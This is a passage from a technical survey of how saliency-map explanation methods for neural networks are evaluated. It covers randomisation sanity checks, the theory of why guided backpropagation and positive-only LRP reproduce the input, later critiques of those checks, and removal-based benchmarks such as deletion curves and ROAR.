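Suppose the patch is y = (1, 0) and four filters are on: (1, 2), (1, −2), (2, 1) and (2, −1). If the weights vᵢ are 1, 1, −1 and −1, the gradient is (−2, 0) and guided backpropagation gives (2, 0). If a new random draw flips the signs of all four weights, the gradient becomes (2, 0) and guided backpropagation gives (4, 0). The gradient now points the opposite way, but the guided map has only doubled in magnitude. Since maps are rescaled for display, a viewer would see the same patch both times. The second components cancel exactly in this example, but with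 random filters they cancel only approximately, and only if there are many filters.

The theorem assumes that all the weights are independent draws from a bell curve with mean zero and standard deviation c. For large N, the average contribution per filter is then

gradient: 0 × (c/√(2π)) × y/‖y‖ = 0

guided backpropagation: (c/√(2π)) × (c/√(2π)) × y/‖y‖ = (c²/2π) × y/‖y‖

where ‖y‖ is the length of y as a vector. The first factor is the average of vᵢ, or of max(vᵢ, 0), and the remaining factors are the average of aᵢwᵢ. Putting the patches back in their places reassembles the image, whichever class was chosen. The proof also ignores the borders and treats all patches as equally long. In a real photograph they are not, so the division by ‖y‖ exaggerates faint patches relative to strong ones. The gradient averages to zero, and what remains of it is noise.

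The DeconvNet leaves out aᵢ on the backward pass, so it averages over all the filters, including those that point away from the patch, and also produces noise. Max-pooling changes this by sending the backward signal only to the position with the largest response, which is usually a unit that was on. This replaces the missing aᵢ, but imperfectly, and Nie and colleagues suggest that the imperfection is why DeconvNet pictures have an odd, texture-like pattern.

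The experiments agree with the theory. With 256 random filters, guided backpropagation produced a recognisable image of the cat, while the DeconvNet and the gradient produced noise. With a max-pooling layer added, the DeconvNet produced the cat too. Small filters mattered a great deal, because a small patch needs fewer filters to average out. When every hidden unit received the whole image, guided backpropagation produced noise with 4,096 units. On a smaller version of the photograph, 70,000 such units still did worse than 64 convolutional filters. The architecture contributes to the failure of guided backpropagation, although the backward rule is the main cause.

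### What training changes

The theorem does not cover trained weights, because they are not random draws. Nie and colleagues argue that a trained network recovers only part of the image, because its filters respond to certain kinds of patch, mostly those with edges, and the backward pass drops the rest. They compared guided backpropagation on a trained VGG-16 with a simple edge detector that subtracts from each pixel its neighbour on the left. The results looked very similar at first glance, but guided backpropagation also removed some of the background, which the detector could not do, so calling the method an edge detector slightly understates what it does.

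Nie and colleagues argue that this filtering is the same for every class because the weights entering two units of VGG-16's first fully connected layer have nearly the same histogram. This argument is weak, because two lists of weights can have the same histogram and still favour entirely different inputs. Their measurements are more convincing. For each of 10,000 ImageNet photographs, they made maps for two randomly chosen classes and computed the distance between the maps. The average distance was much larger for the gradient than for guided backpropagation or the DeconvNet, in both a random and a trained VGG-16. They also altered a photograph of a panda imperceptibly so that the network labelled it "busby", a tall fur hat. The gradient map changed a great deal, while the other two stayed almost the same.

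The panda is the weaker of these two tests, since Ghorbani and colleagues had shown that tiny changes can disrupt a gradient map even when the label stays the same. The class measurements also seem to conflict with Mahendran and Vedaldi, who saw little difference between the gradient maps of different units. Both may be right, because two gradient maps can look alike when they cover the same object, even if their individual pixel values differ.

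In another experiment, Nie and colleagues tested which weights affect guided backpropagation maps. They loaded trained weights into VGG-16 up to a certain layer and left the later layers random. As they added trained convolutional layers, more of the background disappeared from the map. Once the trained weights reached the last group of convolutional layers, loading them into the remaining layers made almost no difference. When they randomised only the first layer of a trained network, the map became blurred.

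Guided backpropagation's maps do change when the early layers are randomised, although Adebayo and colleagues reported that they never changed, however far the randomisation went. *When Explanations Lie* (Sixt, Granz and Landgraf, 2019) traces at least part of the discrepancy to a bug in the 2018 code that kept the maps of guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM identical when the early layers changed. Guided backpropagation still barely responds to the later layers, including the one that produces the class scores, and it still cannot explain why the network chose one class over another. The bug probably also explains the Guided Grad-CAM pictures that made a NIPS reviewer suspicious.

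### Positive-only rules and the loss of the later layers

Sixt and colleagues found the same blindness in methods that the 2018 tests had not covered. Several of these, including Excitation Backprop and a common variant of LRP, pass only positive contributions backwards. Let hᵢ be the output of unit i in one layer, wᵢⱼ its weight into unit j of the next layer, and Rⱼ the score that unit j has received from above. The score of unit i is

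Rᵢ = Σⱼ [ (hᵢwᵢⱼ)⁺ / Σₖ (hₖwₖⱼ)⁺ ] Rⱼ

where⁺ sets negative numbers to zero. The rule divides each upper unit's score among the lower units in proportion to their positive contributions. For a fixed image, this is a multiplication by a matrix with no negative entries, and the whole backward pass multiplies the starting signal by a chain of such matrices, one for each layer.

Long products of non-negative matrices lose information. Suppose that every layer has two units and the matrix

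A = (0.75, 0.25; 0.25, 0.75),

with the two rows separated by a semicolon. The signal for "cat" starts as (1, 0) and the signal for "dog" as (0, 1). The cosine similarity in the last column is 1 when two vectors point in exactly the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles.

| Layers passed | Signal for "cat" | Signal for "dog" | Cosine similarity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 0 |
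| 1 | (0.75, 0.25) | (0.25, 0.75) | 0.60 |
| 2 | (0.625, 0.375) | (0.375, 0.625) | 0.88 |
| 5 | (0.516, 0.484) | (0.484, 0.516) | 0.998 |

Each layer mixes the two signals and nothing ever subtracts one from the other, so they can only move closer together. Sixt and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions on the matrices, an infinitely long chain converges to a matrix of rank one, which has the form C = cγᵀ for two fixed vectors c and γ. For any starting signal v,

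Cv = c(γᵀv),

which is the vector c multiplied by a single number. The starting signal can change the size or the sign of the map but not its pattern. Neither the class nor the weights of the last layers can then affect what a viewer sees.

Real networks have a limited number of layers, so the speed at which the chain converges matters. To measure it, Sixt and colleagues replaced the signal at a chosen layer with two random vectors, sent both backwards, and recorded their cosine similarity at each layer below. They applied this measure, which they called cosine similarity convergence, to 200 images with five random vectors each. On VGG-16 and ResNet-50, most of the modified backward rules reached a similarity of at least 0.99. For the positive-only variant of LRP, the median was above 0.999999 even in a network with six layers. Guided backpropagation also converged, although the theorem does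 not apply to it because its extra ReLU makes the backward pass non-linear.

Another test compared the maps for the correct class with maps for a random class. The SSIM was very close to 1 for the methods that converge and between 0.4 and 0.8 for the others. In a photograph of a cat and a dog, the LRP variant gave almost the same map for both animals.

The exceptions support the explanation:

- DeepLIFT did not converge. It tracks positive and negative contributions separately but lets each affect the other. When Sixt and colleagues removed this interaction and changed nothing else, DeepLIFT converged too.
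- The standard form of LRP keeps negative contributions and did not converge. In the networks they studied it is equivalent to gradient times input.
- A variant of LRP that multiplies positive contributions by 5 and negative ones by 4 converged less on VGG-16, but its maps were noisy. On ResNet-50 it still converged considerably.

Methods that use the true gradient, such as SmoothGrad, integrated gradients and Grad-CAM, do not have this problem, and neither do LIME and SHAP, which only query the model.

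Some earlier fixes did not remove the cause of the problem. The contrastive version of Excitation Backprop, which did well in the pointing game, introduces negative numbers only at the last layer. This makes the maps differ between classes, but the layers below still converge. Sixt and colleagues expect the maps to become insensitive to the class again in a network with more fully connected layers.

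They also suggest that few people had noticed because most photographs in the standard collections contain a single class of object, so viewers rarely saw two classes get the same map. Without a correct map to compare with, it was also easy to blame the network for a strange result rather than the method.

Zheng, Sang and Xu (2025), in *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective*, argue that convergence is not the full explanation. In their account, guided backpropagation and the positive-only rules all remove terms that point away from the input, so the signal becomes more like the input at every layer. Their version of the image-recovery theorem requires random weights that favour no direction, of which the bell curve used by Nie and colleagues is only one example. To test this, they drew the weights of VGG-16 from different distributions. Those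 without a preferred direction recovered the input about equally well, and one with a preferred direction did clearly worse.

Zheng and colleagues object to Sixt and colleagues' account because a converged chain should give the same map after any change to the top layers. When they set most of the weights in those layers to zero instead of randomising them, the maps lost much of their content. This shows that the kind of change matters, but it does not cleanly refute the account, because the convergence theorem excludes matrices with empty columns, and deleting nearly all the weights of a layer is likely to produce them. Both accounts agree that discarding negative signals makes a map resemble the image and depend less on the weights.

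### Which mechanism explains which failure

| Method | What remains after randomisation | Main reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gradient times input, integrated gradients | The outline of the input, with random signs | Multiplication by the input |
| Guided backpropagation | A picture close to the image | The backward ReLU, helped by small filters |
| DeconvNet | A similar picture with texture-like patterns | The backward ReLU together with max-pooling |
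| Guided Grad-CAM | Fine detail of the image | Multiplication by the guided backpropagation map |
| Excitation Backprop, positive-only LRP | Nearly the same map until the randomisation reaches the early layers | Convergence of non-negative matrices |

An untrained convolution marks edges in the input, but the table has no row for this effect because it does not make a method fail the randomisation test. The plain gradient is also affected, yet it passes on deep networks because random weights in the later layers add noise that hides the edges. Guided backpropagation and the DeconvNet remove the negative half of that noise, and the positive half adds up to a picture of the input.

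## 2018 to 2026: objections to the randomisation tests and repaired versions

Critics of the randomisation tests argue that the saliency methods were only partly to blame for the 2018 failures. They also point to how researchers displayed and compared the maps, the datasets they used, or the randomisation itself, which can leave more of a network intact than it seems to. The critics mostly accept that a map should depend on the model it explains, but they dispute what a high or low similarity score proves.

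### Dropped signs and black pixels

Sundararajan and Taly had invented integrated gradients with Yan. Their 2018 note traced the near-perfect correlation between the method's MNIST attributions before and after randomisation to two causes: the comparison ignored the attributions' signs, and it included black pixels, which score zero for any network.

Shared zeros have a surprisingly large effect on a rank correlation. Suppose that a share z of the pixels is zero in both maps and that the other scores are positive and completely unrelated. For a large image, the correlation is then

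ρ = 3z / (3z + (1 − z)²)

This gives 0.86 if half the pixels are zero, in line with the simulation in the note. A typical MNIST image is nearly 80% black, which gives about 0.98, so two maps can agree almost perfectly when they share only the background.

With the black pixels excluded, a correlation of about 0.4 remained. To interpret it, Sundararajan and Taly multiplied the digits by pairs of unrelated random vectors and found an average correlation of 0.424 between the products. The remaining agreement was therefore about what the input alone would produce.

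They also objected to how the maps were displayed. When they showed positive and negative scores separately, parts of a digit 8 switched sign as the randomisation progressed. The trained network's map marked whole strokes, while the later maps were broken up. Stretching every map to the full range of brightness also hid that the sum of the scores fell as the network lost its ability to recognise the digit.

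Adebayo and colleagues partly accepted the objection in their full paper. Their best reply is that people see the maps as pictures, many of which show absolute values. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) points out that some of the 2018 measures distinguished between maps that looked very similar. Sundararajan and Taly agreed that nobody had established how viewers interpret such differences, and did not claim to have shown that integrated gradients is trustworthy.

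### When the task hides the difference

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, questioned the choice of images. An MNIST image contains only a digit. If an untrained network also responds to the digit, correct saliency maps would highlight it for both the trained and untrained networks, and their similarity would not count against the method. ImageNet photographs may have the same problem, since many show a single object in the centre.

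They put the argument in terms of a causal graph, in which arrows run from causes to effects. The task T determines which images X appear in the test and what the trained model M learns, and the map S depends on both the image and the model. Besides the direct effect of M on S, there is an indirect route, M ← T → X → S, which Yona and Greenfeld call confounding. Their remedy is to average the difference between the maps over several tasks:

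Λ(x) = Σₜ [S(x; Mₜ) − S(x; M′)] × Pr(T = t | X = x)

Here Mₜ is a model trained on task t and M′ is a random one.

For one alternative task, they cut the bottom half off about half of the MNIST digits and trained a network to tell cut digits from whole ones. Guided backpropagation had failed the test with a network that reads digits, but on a whole digit it gave this new network a clearly different map from the random network's. If the two tasks are equally likely beforehand, a whole digit is twice as likely to come from the ordinary task, because the other task cuts half its images. The weights in the formula are therefore 2/3 and 1/3. If the difference between the maps is zero on the ordinary task and d on the new one, then Λ = d/3, and guided backpropagation passes.

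This shows that the revised test is lenient. A method passes if its maps change on any one of the tasks, unless differences happen to cancel. Yona and Greenfeld themselves suspect that the condition is too weak to separate the existing methods. "Confounding" also seems the wrong word, because the original test compares two maps of the same image, and holding the image fixed already blocks the indirect route. Their warning against generalising from one kind of task is still reasonable.

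Their other experiments are harder to dismiss, because they designed the tasks to make clear which object a correct map should highlight. In one, they added a rectangle, an empty circle or nothing to each digit. One network learned to identify the addition and another to read the digit, both with 99% accuracy. In the other, they paired small photographs, one from each of two groups of five classes, such as an espresso and a baboon. The label depended only on the photograph from the first group, and a ResNet-18 reached about 77% accuracy. In the maps they print, the gradient and guided backpropagation both highlight the object that determined the label, while the random network's maps of the pairs cover both photographs.

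An edge detector would have outlined the shape and the digit for both networks, so guided backpropagation must be using something that training changed. This fits the finding by Nie and colleagues that trained convolutional filters remove part of the image. It does not answer the objection by Sixt and colleagues that the maps hardly depend on the later layers or on the chosen class. The networks trained on shapes and digits may differ in every layer, so comparing them cannot show which layers the maps reflect. The comparison also relies on example pictures and does not measure how similar the maps are.

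### From photographs to sentences and object detectors

Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification*, ran the tests on an Inception network for photographs and on BERT, a language model they had fine-tuned to classify sentences as positive or negative. They computed integrated gradients in its usual form and in a version that omits the factor (x − x′).

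On photographs, omitting the factor roughly halved the SSIM between the maps before and after randomisation, which confirms that much of the similarity came from the input. On text, omitting it made little difference, and the median cosine similarity was close to zero with or without it.

The difference comes from how language models represent words. BERT turns each token, a word or a piece of one, into a long list of numbers. Integrated gradients scores every number in the list, and Kokhlikyan and colleagues add these scores to get one per token. Suppose a token differs from the baseline by (1, −2, 1). If the average gradients along the path are (2, −1, 0), its score is 2 + 2 + 0 = 4. If randomisation changes the gradients to (1, 2, 0), the score becomes 1 − 4 + 0 = −3. Randomisation can therefore change both the size and the sign of a token's score, whereas a black pixel's score stays at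 zero whatever happens to the gradient.

However, some of the contrast between images and text comes from measuring them differently, with SSIM for images and cosine similarity for text. The appendix also reports rank correlations, which fell to about zero on photographs for both versions of the method as soon as the last layer was randomised. By this measure, images and text look much more alike. The averages also come from only ten inputs per model. The experiment is still good evidence that integrated gradients should be tested again on text rather than judged by its results on photographs.

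The tests' results also vary within computer vision. Padmanabhan and colleagues extended the tests to object detectors in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023). A detector predicts the position of a box as well as a class, so they made maps for both. They concluded that the results depended more on the detector than on the saliency method, and that sensitivity also varied between object classes. A pass or fail therefore applies to a particular combination of method, model and task.

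### Why noisy maps score well

*Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks for Evaluations of Deep Neural Network Explanations* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2023) starts from a conflict between two tests. Guided backpropagation and several variants of LRP did worse than the gradient, gradient times input and integrated gradients when the researchers randomised the network. They did better when the researchers blurred the regions that each map ranked highest and measured how far the network's prediction fell. The results came from 1,000 ImageNet photographs and three networks. Binder and four of his co-authors had helped to invent LRP, so they had an interest in explaining its poor score, but readers can check the mathematical arguments for themselves.

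The first argument concerns SSIM. For the same small window in two maps, A and B, it is

SSIM = [(2μ_A μ_B + C₁) / (μ_A² + μ_B² + C₁)] × [(2σ_AB + C₂) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C₂)]

where μ is the mean score in the window, σ² the variance, σ_AB the covariance between the maps, and C₁ and C₂ are small constants. The covariance is high when the two maps rise and fall at the same pixels.

Consider a method that ignores the model completely. Its maps before and after randomisation are identical, so the SSIM is 1. Suppose that the variance in the window is 0.01, and add independent noise with a variance of 0.03 to each map. The means stay the same on average, so the first factor is still about 1. The covariance also stays at 0.01, because the two lots of noise are unrelated, but each variance rises to 0.04. With C₂ = 0.0009, a common choice for maps scaled from 0 to 1, the result is

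(2 × 0.01 + 0.0009) / (0.04 + 0.04 + 0.0009) ≈ 0.26

The method has become less informative, yet it now appears far more sensitive to the model. With pure noise of the same total variance, the SSIM falls to about 0.01. Binder and colleagues prove more generally that if the means are fixed and the covariance cannot be negative, the expected SSIM is lowest when the covariance is zero.

This matters for the 2018 results because the gradients of deep ReLU networks behave much like noise. The plain gradient may have scored well partly because its maps are noisy, and SSIM cannot distinguish that noise from real sensitivity to the weights. The argument undermines only good scores, because noise makes two maps less alike and so cannot explain why a method's maps stay nearly the same after the weights are randomised.

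### What randomising from the top leaves in place

The second argument does offer an excuse for maps that stay similar. Partway through the cascade, a network consists of trained lower layers φ and random upper layers g, so that its output is g(φ(x)). The argument then runs as follows:

1. If φ does not respond to some part of the image, such as a smooth patch of lake, that part cannot affect the output, whatever g does.
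2. A faithful map therefore gives the lake a low score both before and after g is randomised.
3. The two maps agree about the lake because they are both correct.

Binder and colleagues tested this by replacing the weights above VGG-16's twelfth layer with five different sets of random weights. The LRP maps still marked the outline of a fish and the contours of the fingers holding it, and left the lake and grass mostly dark.

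Strong signals also tend to survive. Suppose that some units at the top of φ have large outputs, at least K times those of a second group of units, and that the next layer multiplies everything by random weights centred on zero. When the large outputs make a positive total contribution, the probability that the small ones contribute at least as much is no more than

(1/π) × arctan(γ/K), with γ = √(number of small outputs / number of large outputs)

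If the groups are the same size and K is 10, this is about 3%. If there are 100 small outputs for every large one, it rises to 25%, so the effect depends on strong signals not being too rare. Gradient times input, Shapley values and some forms of LRP tend to give higher absolute scores to inputs that contribute more, so their maps are likely to stay bright in the same regions.

Skip connections, used in networks such as ResNet, preserve even more because they add a layer's unchanged input to its output. When Binder and colleagues randomised one convolutional layer near the top of a ResNet-34, the scores of the 1,000 classes still correlated with the original ones. The LRP map barely changed, because most of it passed through the skip connection. A very different map would have been wrong, since the network was still computing something similar.

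These arguments are a weaker defence of the failing methods than they may seem. The skip-connection experiment left the final layer trained, whereas the cascade randomises that layer first, which makes the class scores meaningless. The result on large outputs concerns the size of contributions, but random weights also have random signs, so signed scores should still change. Most importantly, no trained features remain once the cascade has randomised every layer. Nie and colleagues showed that guided backpropagation can reproduce the image from a completely random network, which surviving features cannot explain.

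In a 2022 preprint, Binder and colleagues argued against using top-down randomisation to rank saliency methods. They were somewhat milder in the version published in 2023, where they warned against relying on any single test. In both versions, they accepted top-down randomisation as a binary check of whether randomisation affects the explanation at all.

### A competition between classes

The earliest repair changed the saliency methods so that they would pass the randomisation tests. In *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks*, Gupta and Arora (2019) made gradient times input maps of a handwritten 3 for several labels and noticed that the 3 was visible in every map. They proposed a method that compares each pixel's scores across labels. A pixel keeps a positive score for the chosen label only if no other label gives it a higher score, and a negative score only if no other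 label gives it a lower one. The method sets all other pixels to zero.

The table applies the rule to four made-up pixels, with "3" as the chosen label.

| Pixel | Score for "3" | Score for "5" | Score for "7" | Final map for "3" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.2 | −0.1 | 0.6 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0 |
| 3 | −0.3 | 0.1 | 0.2 | −0.3 |
| 4 | −0.2 | −0.4 | 0.3 | 0 |

In a randomised network with k classes, each label is equally likely to give a pixel its highest score, so Gupta and Arora conclude that the pixel becomes zero with probability 1 − 1/k. Their figure leaves out the pixels that survive by having the lowest negative score, so the share that survives is closer to 2/k. That is only 0.2% for the 1,000 ImageNet classes and about a fifth for ten digits.

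Their pictures match the theory. On VGG-19, the map of a bird went almost blank when they randomised any single layer, while ordinary gradient times input still showed the bird. The rule also removed most of the bird from LRP maps on VGG-16, and the digit from the maps of a network trained on shuffled MNIST labels.

Passing in this way does not make the maps more accurate. The competition would delete a husky's fur from the "husky" map if the fur counted slightly more towards "wolf", even though it may be real evidence for "husky". If Binder and colleagues are right that a partly randomised network still relies on many of the same regions, a blank map of that network is also misleading. Gupta and Arora say only that their rule possibly improves the maps, and their main evidence from trained networks is that the maps look about as good as before. They also call for subtler tests than randomising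 a whole layer.

### Smoothing the maps or measuring their complexity

In *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024) instead proposed two repaired versions of the test, which deal with noise in different ways.

The smoothed test averages each network's maps over N noisy copies of the image, as SmoothGrad does, and only then compares them:

q = ρ( (1/N) Σᵢ E(x + gᵢ, θ), (1/N) Σᵢ E(x + gᵢ, θ′) )

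Here gᵢ is the noise, ρ is a similarity measure such as SSIM, and θ and θ′ are the trained and randomised weights. The test also randomises from the bottom layer upwards, so that trained early layers cannot pass on their features. The results stabilised at about N = 50.

Smoothing sharply raised the SSIM of the gradient and SmoothGrad, which is a worse result, and hardly affected guided backpropagation or positive-only LRP, as expected from Binder and colleagues' argument about noise. But the largest gap in SSIM between any two methods shrank only slightly, from 0.38 to 0.34 on VGG-16 and from 0.50 to 0.46 on ResNet-18, so noise accounts for only a small part of the differences between methods. Hedström and colleagues also acknowledge that noise may be a real property of a method, in which case removing it before the test makes the results better or worse for maps that nobody would use in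 practice.

The complexity-based test avoids comparing the two maps pixel by pixel. It sorts the scores in a map into bins, calculates the share p_b of pixels in each bin b, and measures how evenly they are spread:

ξ(e) = −Σ_b p_b log p_b

q = [ξ(e′) − ξ(e)] / ξ(e)

where e is the map for the trained network and e′ the map for a fully randomised one. A network with random weights should produce a less orderly map, so a sensitive method should have a positive q. For example, if a map's scores fall into four bins in the proportions 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, then ξ is 0.94. If randomisation spreads them evenly, ξ rises to 1.39 and q is about 0.47.

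The test requires only two maps per image, but it doesn't measure where the scores are. If randomisation moved all the highlights from a horse to an empty corner without changing their values, q would still be zero. A method could also get a high q by adding noise only when the network is randomised.

The new test changed the order of the methods considerably. Guided backpropagation, which had failed the 2018 tests most clearly, now ranked above the gradient and SmoothGrad. No method came first across all the networks and datasets. Hedström and colleagues also included a fake method that returns random scores. It generally ranked lower than in the original test, as it should, but in some settings LRP, Grad-CAM or SmoothGrad ranked below it by small margins.

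To find out which test was most reliable, the researchers disturbed the inputs and the networks' weights. A good test should give stable results after a minor disturbance and different results after a disruptive one. They scored the tests from 0 to 1 on these two requirements in 16 settings. The complexity-based test did best in nine, the smoothed test in seven and the original in none. The averages were close, at 0.65, 0.62 and 0.61, and many of the differences were within the margin of error. Because the score measures consistency, a test can also score well and still be wrong.

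Every method Hedström and colleagues examined changed to some degree when the network was randomised, so they count all of them, including guided backpropagation, as passing the binary test. That test is therefore very easy to pass, and the important result in practice is which weights have to change before the map changes.

### Reading a single result: SplitLRP

SplitLRP is a saliency method from 2026. When the last three layers of VGG16, which are fully connected, are randomised, the rank correlation between its maps before and after stays near 1. These layers combine the network's features into class scores, and the 13 convolutional layers below them keep their trained weights.

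Two explanations from the earlier debates could apply. Binder and colleagues would expect some similarity, because the convolutional layers still respond strongly to the same parts of the image. Sixt and colleagues' work suggests that the backward pass may also lose the information from the upper layers. If the correlation was calculated from signed scores, the first explanation would not easily account for a value near 1, because random weights should turn some of the evidence for a class into evidence against it.

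Two comparisons would help decide between the explanations. The first is to use the trained network to make maps for the "cat" and "dog" classes on a photograph containing both animals. If the maps are nearly identical, the method is losing information about the class, and the randomisation is not the cause. The second is to randomise the convolutional layers as well. If the maps then change substantially, they reflect what those layers learned.

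On present evidence, the result counts against using SplitLRP to explain why VGG16 scored one class above another, because the ranking of the pixels hardly depends on the weights that determine which class scores higher. It does not show that the maps are wrong about which regions the convolutional layers detect, and a lower correlation would not have shown that they were right. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) treats the check as a necessary condition that even the simplest explanation method should meet. A method with a correlation of 0.3 is not necessarily better than one with 0.5, since adding noise to the second method's maps could lower its correlation to 0.3.

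## Tests that do not ask for human agreement: removing inputs and planting features

A randomisation test can rule out a saliency method, but passing the test does not show that the method's maps are accurate. Researchers have mostly used two kinds of test to score accuracy without going back to annotators' outlines. A removal test deletes the inputs that a map ranks highest and measures how far the model's output or accuracy falls. In a planted-feature test, researchers build a model or dataset so that they know which feature the model uses, then check whether the map highlights it. Both compare the map with the model's behaviour, but each relies on its own assumption.

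### Pixel flipping and deletion curves

Removal tests are older than the randomisation tests. Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, argued that a map represents the classifier's view, so it need not match human intuition or concentrate on the object. They extended a test called pixel flipping, which had worked on black-and-white images, to colour photographs:

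1. Divide the photograph into regions of 9 by 9 pixels and rank them by their scores in the map.
2. Replace the highest-ranked region with random pixel values and record the classifier's output for the class it originally predicted.
3. Do the same with the next region, and continue for 100 regions, or 15.7% of the photograph.

If f is the classifier's output, x⁽ᵏ⁾ the image after k replacements and L the number of steps, the score is the average drop in output:

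AOPC = (1/(L + 1)) Σₖ [f(x⁽⁰⁾) − f(x⁽ᵏ⁾)], for k from 0 to L

AOPC stands for "area over the perturbation curve". Suppose removing three regions in the order a map ranks them lowers the output from 0.9 to 0.5, 0.3 and then 0.2. The drops from the original output, counting zero before any removal, are 0, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.7, and the score is their average, 0.425. A second map that ranks the same regions in a different order might lower the output to 0.8, 0.6 and then 0.2, for a score of 0.275. The first map scores higher because it puts the region whose removal lowers the output most first.

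On 5,040 photographs from each of three collections, LRP had the highest scores, followed by the DeconvNet and then the gradient, which did worse than a random order on one collection. All five researchers had helped to invent LRP, but they argue that nothing in the test favours it. The DeconvNet's good result is more worrying, because its maps depend little on the class they are meant to explain. Scrambling the most structured parts of a photograph probably harms most classifiers, so a method can get a decent score just by finding structure.

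Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, introduced the versions that became standard. The deletion curve plots the probability of the predicted class as pixels are removed, starting with those the map ranks highest. The insertion curve plots it as pixels are added in the same order. A map scores well if the area under the deletion curve is small and the area under the insertion curve is large.

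Petsiuk and colleagues represented missing pixels differently for the deletion and insertion curves. For deletion, they set pixels to a constant value, because a good classifier can often infer the contents of a small blurred patch from its surroundings. For insertion, they started from a blurred copy of the photograph, warning that the classifier might classify an oval region pasted onto a plain canvas as a balloon.

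According to *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022), deletion gives better scores to sharp maps and insertion gives better scores to spread-out ones, which is why RISE does especially well on insertion and the paper's own method does especially well on deletion. The paper recommends deletion because the curve starts from the real photograph and the first steps stay close to that photograph.

### Retraining on the damaged images

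In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) measured how much of a classifier's failure on images with deleted pixels comes from the images being unlike those it was trained on, a problem that Sundararajan and colleagues had raised. They replaced a random 90% of the pixels in every ImageNet photograph with the average colour. A ResNet-50 trained on ordinary photographs classified 76.68% of ordinary photographs correctly, but only 0.5% of the damaged ones. A new ResNet-50 trained on damaged photographs reached 63.53% on damaged ones. Most of the information needed for classification was still there, and the first network failed mainly because it had never seen such pictures.

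Their remedy is called ROAR, for "remove and retrain":

1. Train a network and compute a map for every image in both the training set and the test set.
2. In each image, replace the highest-ranked 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90 per cent of the pixels with the average colour.
3. Train a new network of the same design, from random weights, on the altered training images.
4. Measure its accuracy on the altered test images. The further it falls, the better the ranking.
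5. Compare the result with two rankings that ignore the network, a random one and one from an edge detector.

Hooker and colleagues tested the effect of retraining on a small artificial dataset in which only 4 of the 16 features carried information about the label. They deleted features in the worst possible order, with the useless ones first. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly, as if the informative features had been deleted first. With retraining, it did not fall until all 12 useless features were gone.

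They then applied ROAR to ImageNet, Birdsnap (photographs of birds) and Food 101 (photographs of dishes). They made 540 altered datasets, including those for a variant that keeps the top-ranked pixels instead of deleting them, and trained five networks on each. The results were much the same on all three collections.

| Ranking | Loss of accuracy compared with a random ranking |
| --- | --- |
| Gradient, integrated gradients, guided backpropagation | Smaller |
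| The same methods with SmoothGrad | Smaller |
| The same methods with every score squared | Slightly larger |
| The same methods with SmoothGrad-Squared or VarGrad | Much larger |

SmoothGrad-Squared squares each noisy map before averaging, while VarGrad takes the variance of the noisy maps instead of their mean. Hooker and colleagues could not fully explain why these two did so well, but they noticed that both tended to remove whole objects, whereas the other methods removed scattered pixels.

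ROAR tests each map on a newly trained network, not the one that produced the map, so the poor results for three popular methods in the first row of the table do not by themselves show that their maps are unfaithful. Suppose every horse photograph in a collection has a watermark, and the original network uses only the watermark to recognise horses. A perfectly faithful map marks the watermark, ROAR deletes it, and the new network learns to recognise the horse instead. Accuracy hardly falls, so the faithful map scores about as badly as one that marks empty sky. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge this problem with redundant features, and test several levels of deletion partly to catch it.

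The shape of the deleted region may also give away the label. The new network could learn to recognise a horse from a horse-shaped grey hole, much as the positions of selected words can reveal a text classifier's answer. This would make some maps look worse than they are. ROAR is best read as a measure of how much information about the label is lost when the top-ranked pixels are deleted from a dataset, so the gradient's failure is real but narrower than "no better than random" suggests.

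### Rankings that depend on the details

ROAR gives one score per method and requires a lot of computing, so most researchers kept using removal tests without retraining. Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, examined how reliable those tests are. They borrowed their statistics from psychology, where a test is unreliable if its results vary with who gives it. They treated each of the 10,000 test images in CIFAR-10, a collection of very small photographs, as an examiner who ranks the saliency methods.

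The rankings of the methods agreed poorly from one image to the next. Krippendorff's α, which measures this agreement, is 1 if every image produces the same ranking and 0 if the rankings agree no more than chance would predict. Researchers often regard values below 0.65 as unreliable. The highest α for any version of the tests was 0.48, and it fell to 0.37 without an edge detector that was easy to rank because it differed so much from the real methods. Even when one method clearly ranks first on average over thousands of images, that ranking can therefore be a poor guide to which map to believe for a particular photograph.

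Changing the procedure also changed the averages. When Tomsett and colleagues deleted the most relevant pixels first, gradient times input ranked first if they replaced the pixels with the average colour, and SHAP ranked first if they used random colours. When they deleted the *least* relevant pixels first, which should barely change the output if the map is good, gradient times input ranked last and the edge detector was among the best, although it never uses the network. The edge detector gives low scores to large areas of even colour, and replacing those areas with the average colour removes little information that a classifier uses.

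Tomsett and colleagues studied one network with 86% accuracy and say that their figures do not generalise, so their study shows only that such tests can be unreliable. In *Back to the Baseline* (2024), Picard, Boissin and colleagues found a similar problem on a larger scale. They scored more than 15 saliency methods on over 2,000 ImageNet photographs with a ResNet-50, varying only the baseline, the content that replaces a deleted pixel. Their 11 baselines included zeros, average colours, several kinds of noise and shuffled pieces of the image. The ranking by deletion score depended heavily on the baseline, so anyone promoting a method could choose a baseline that favours it.

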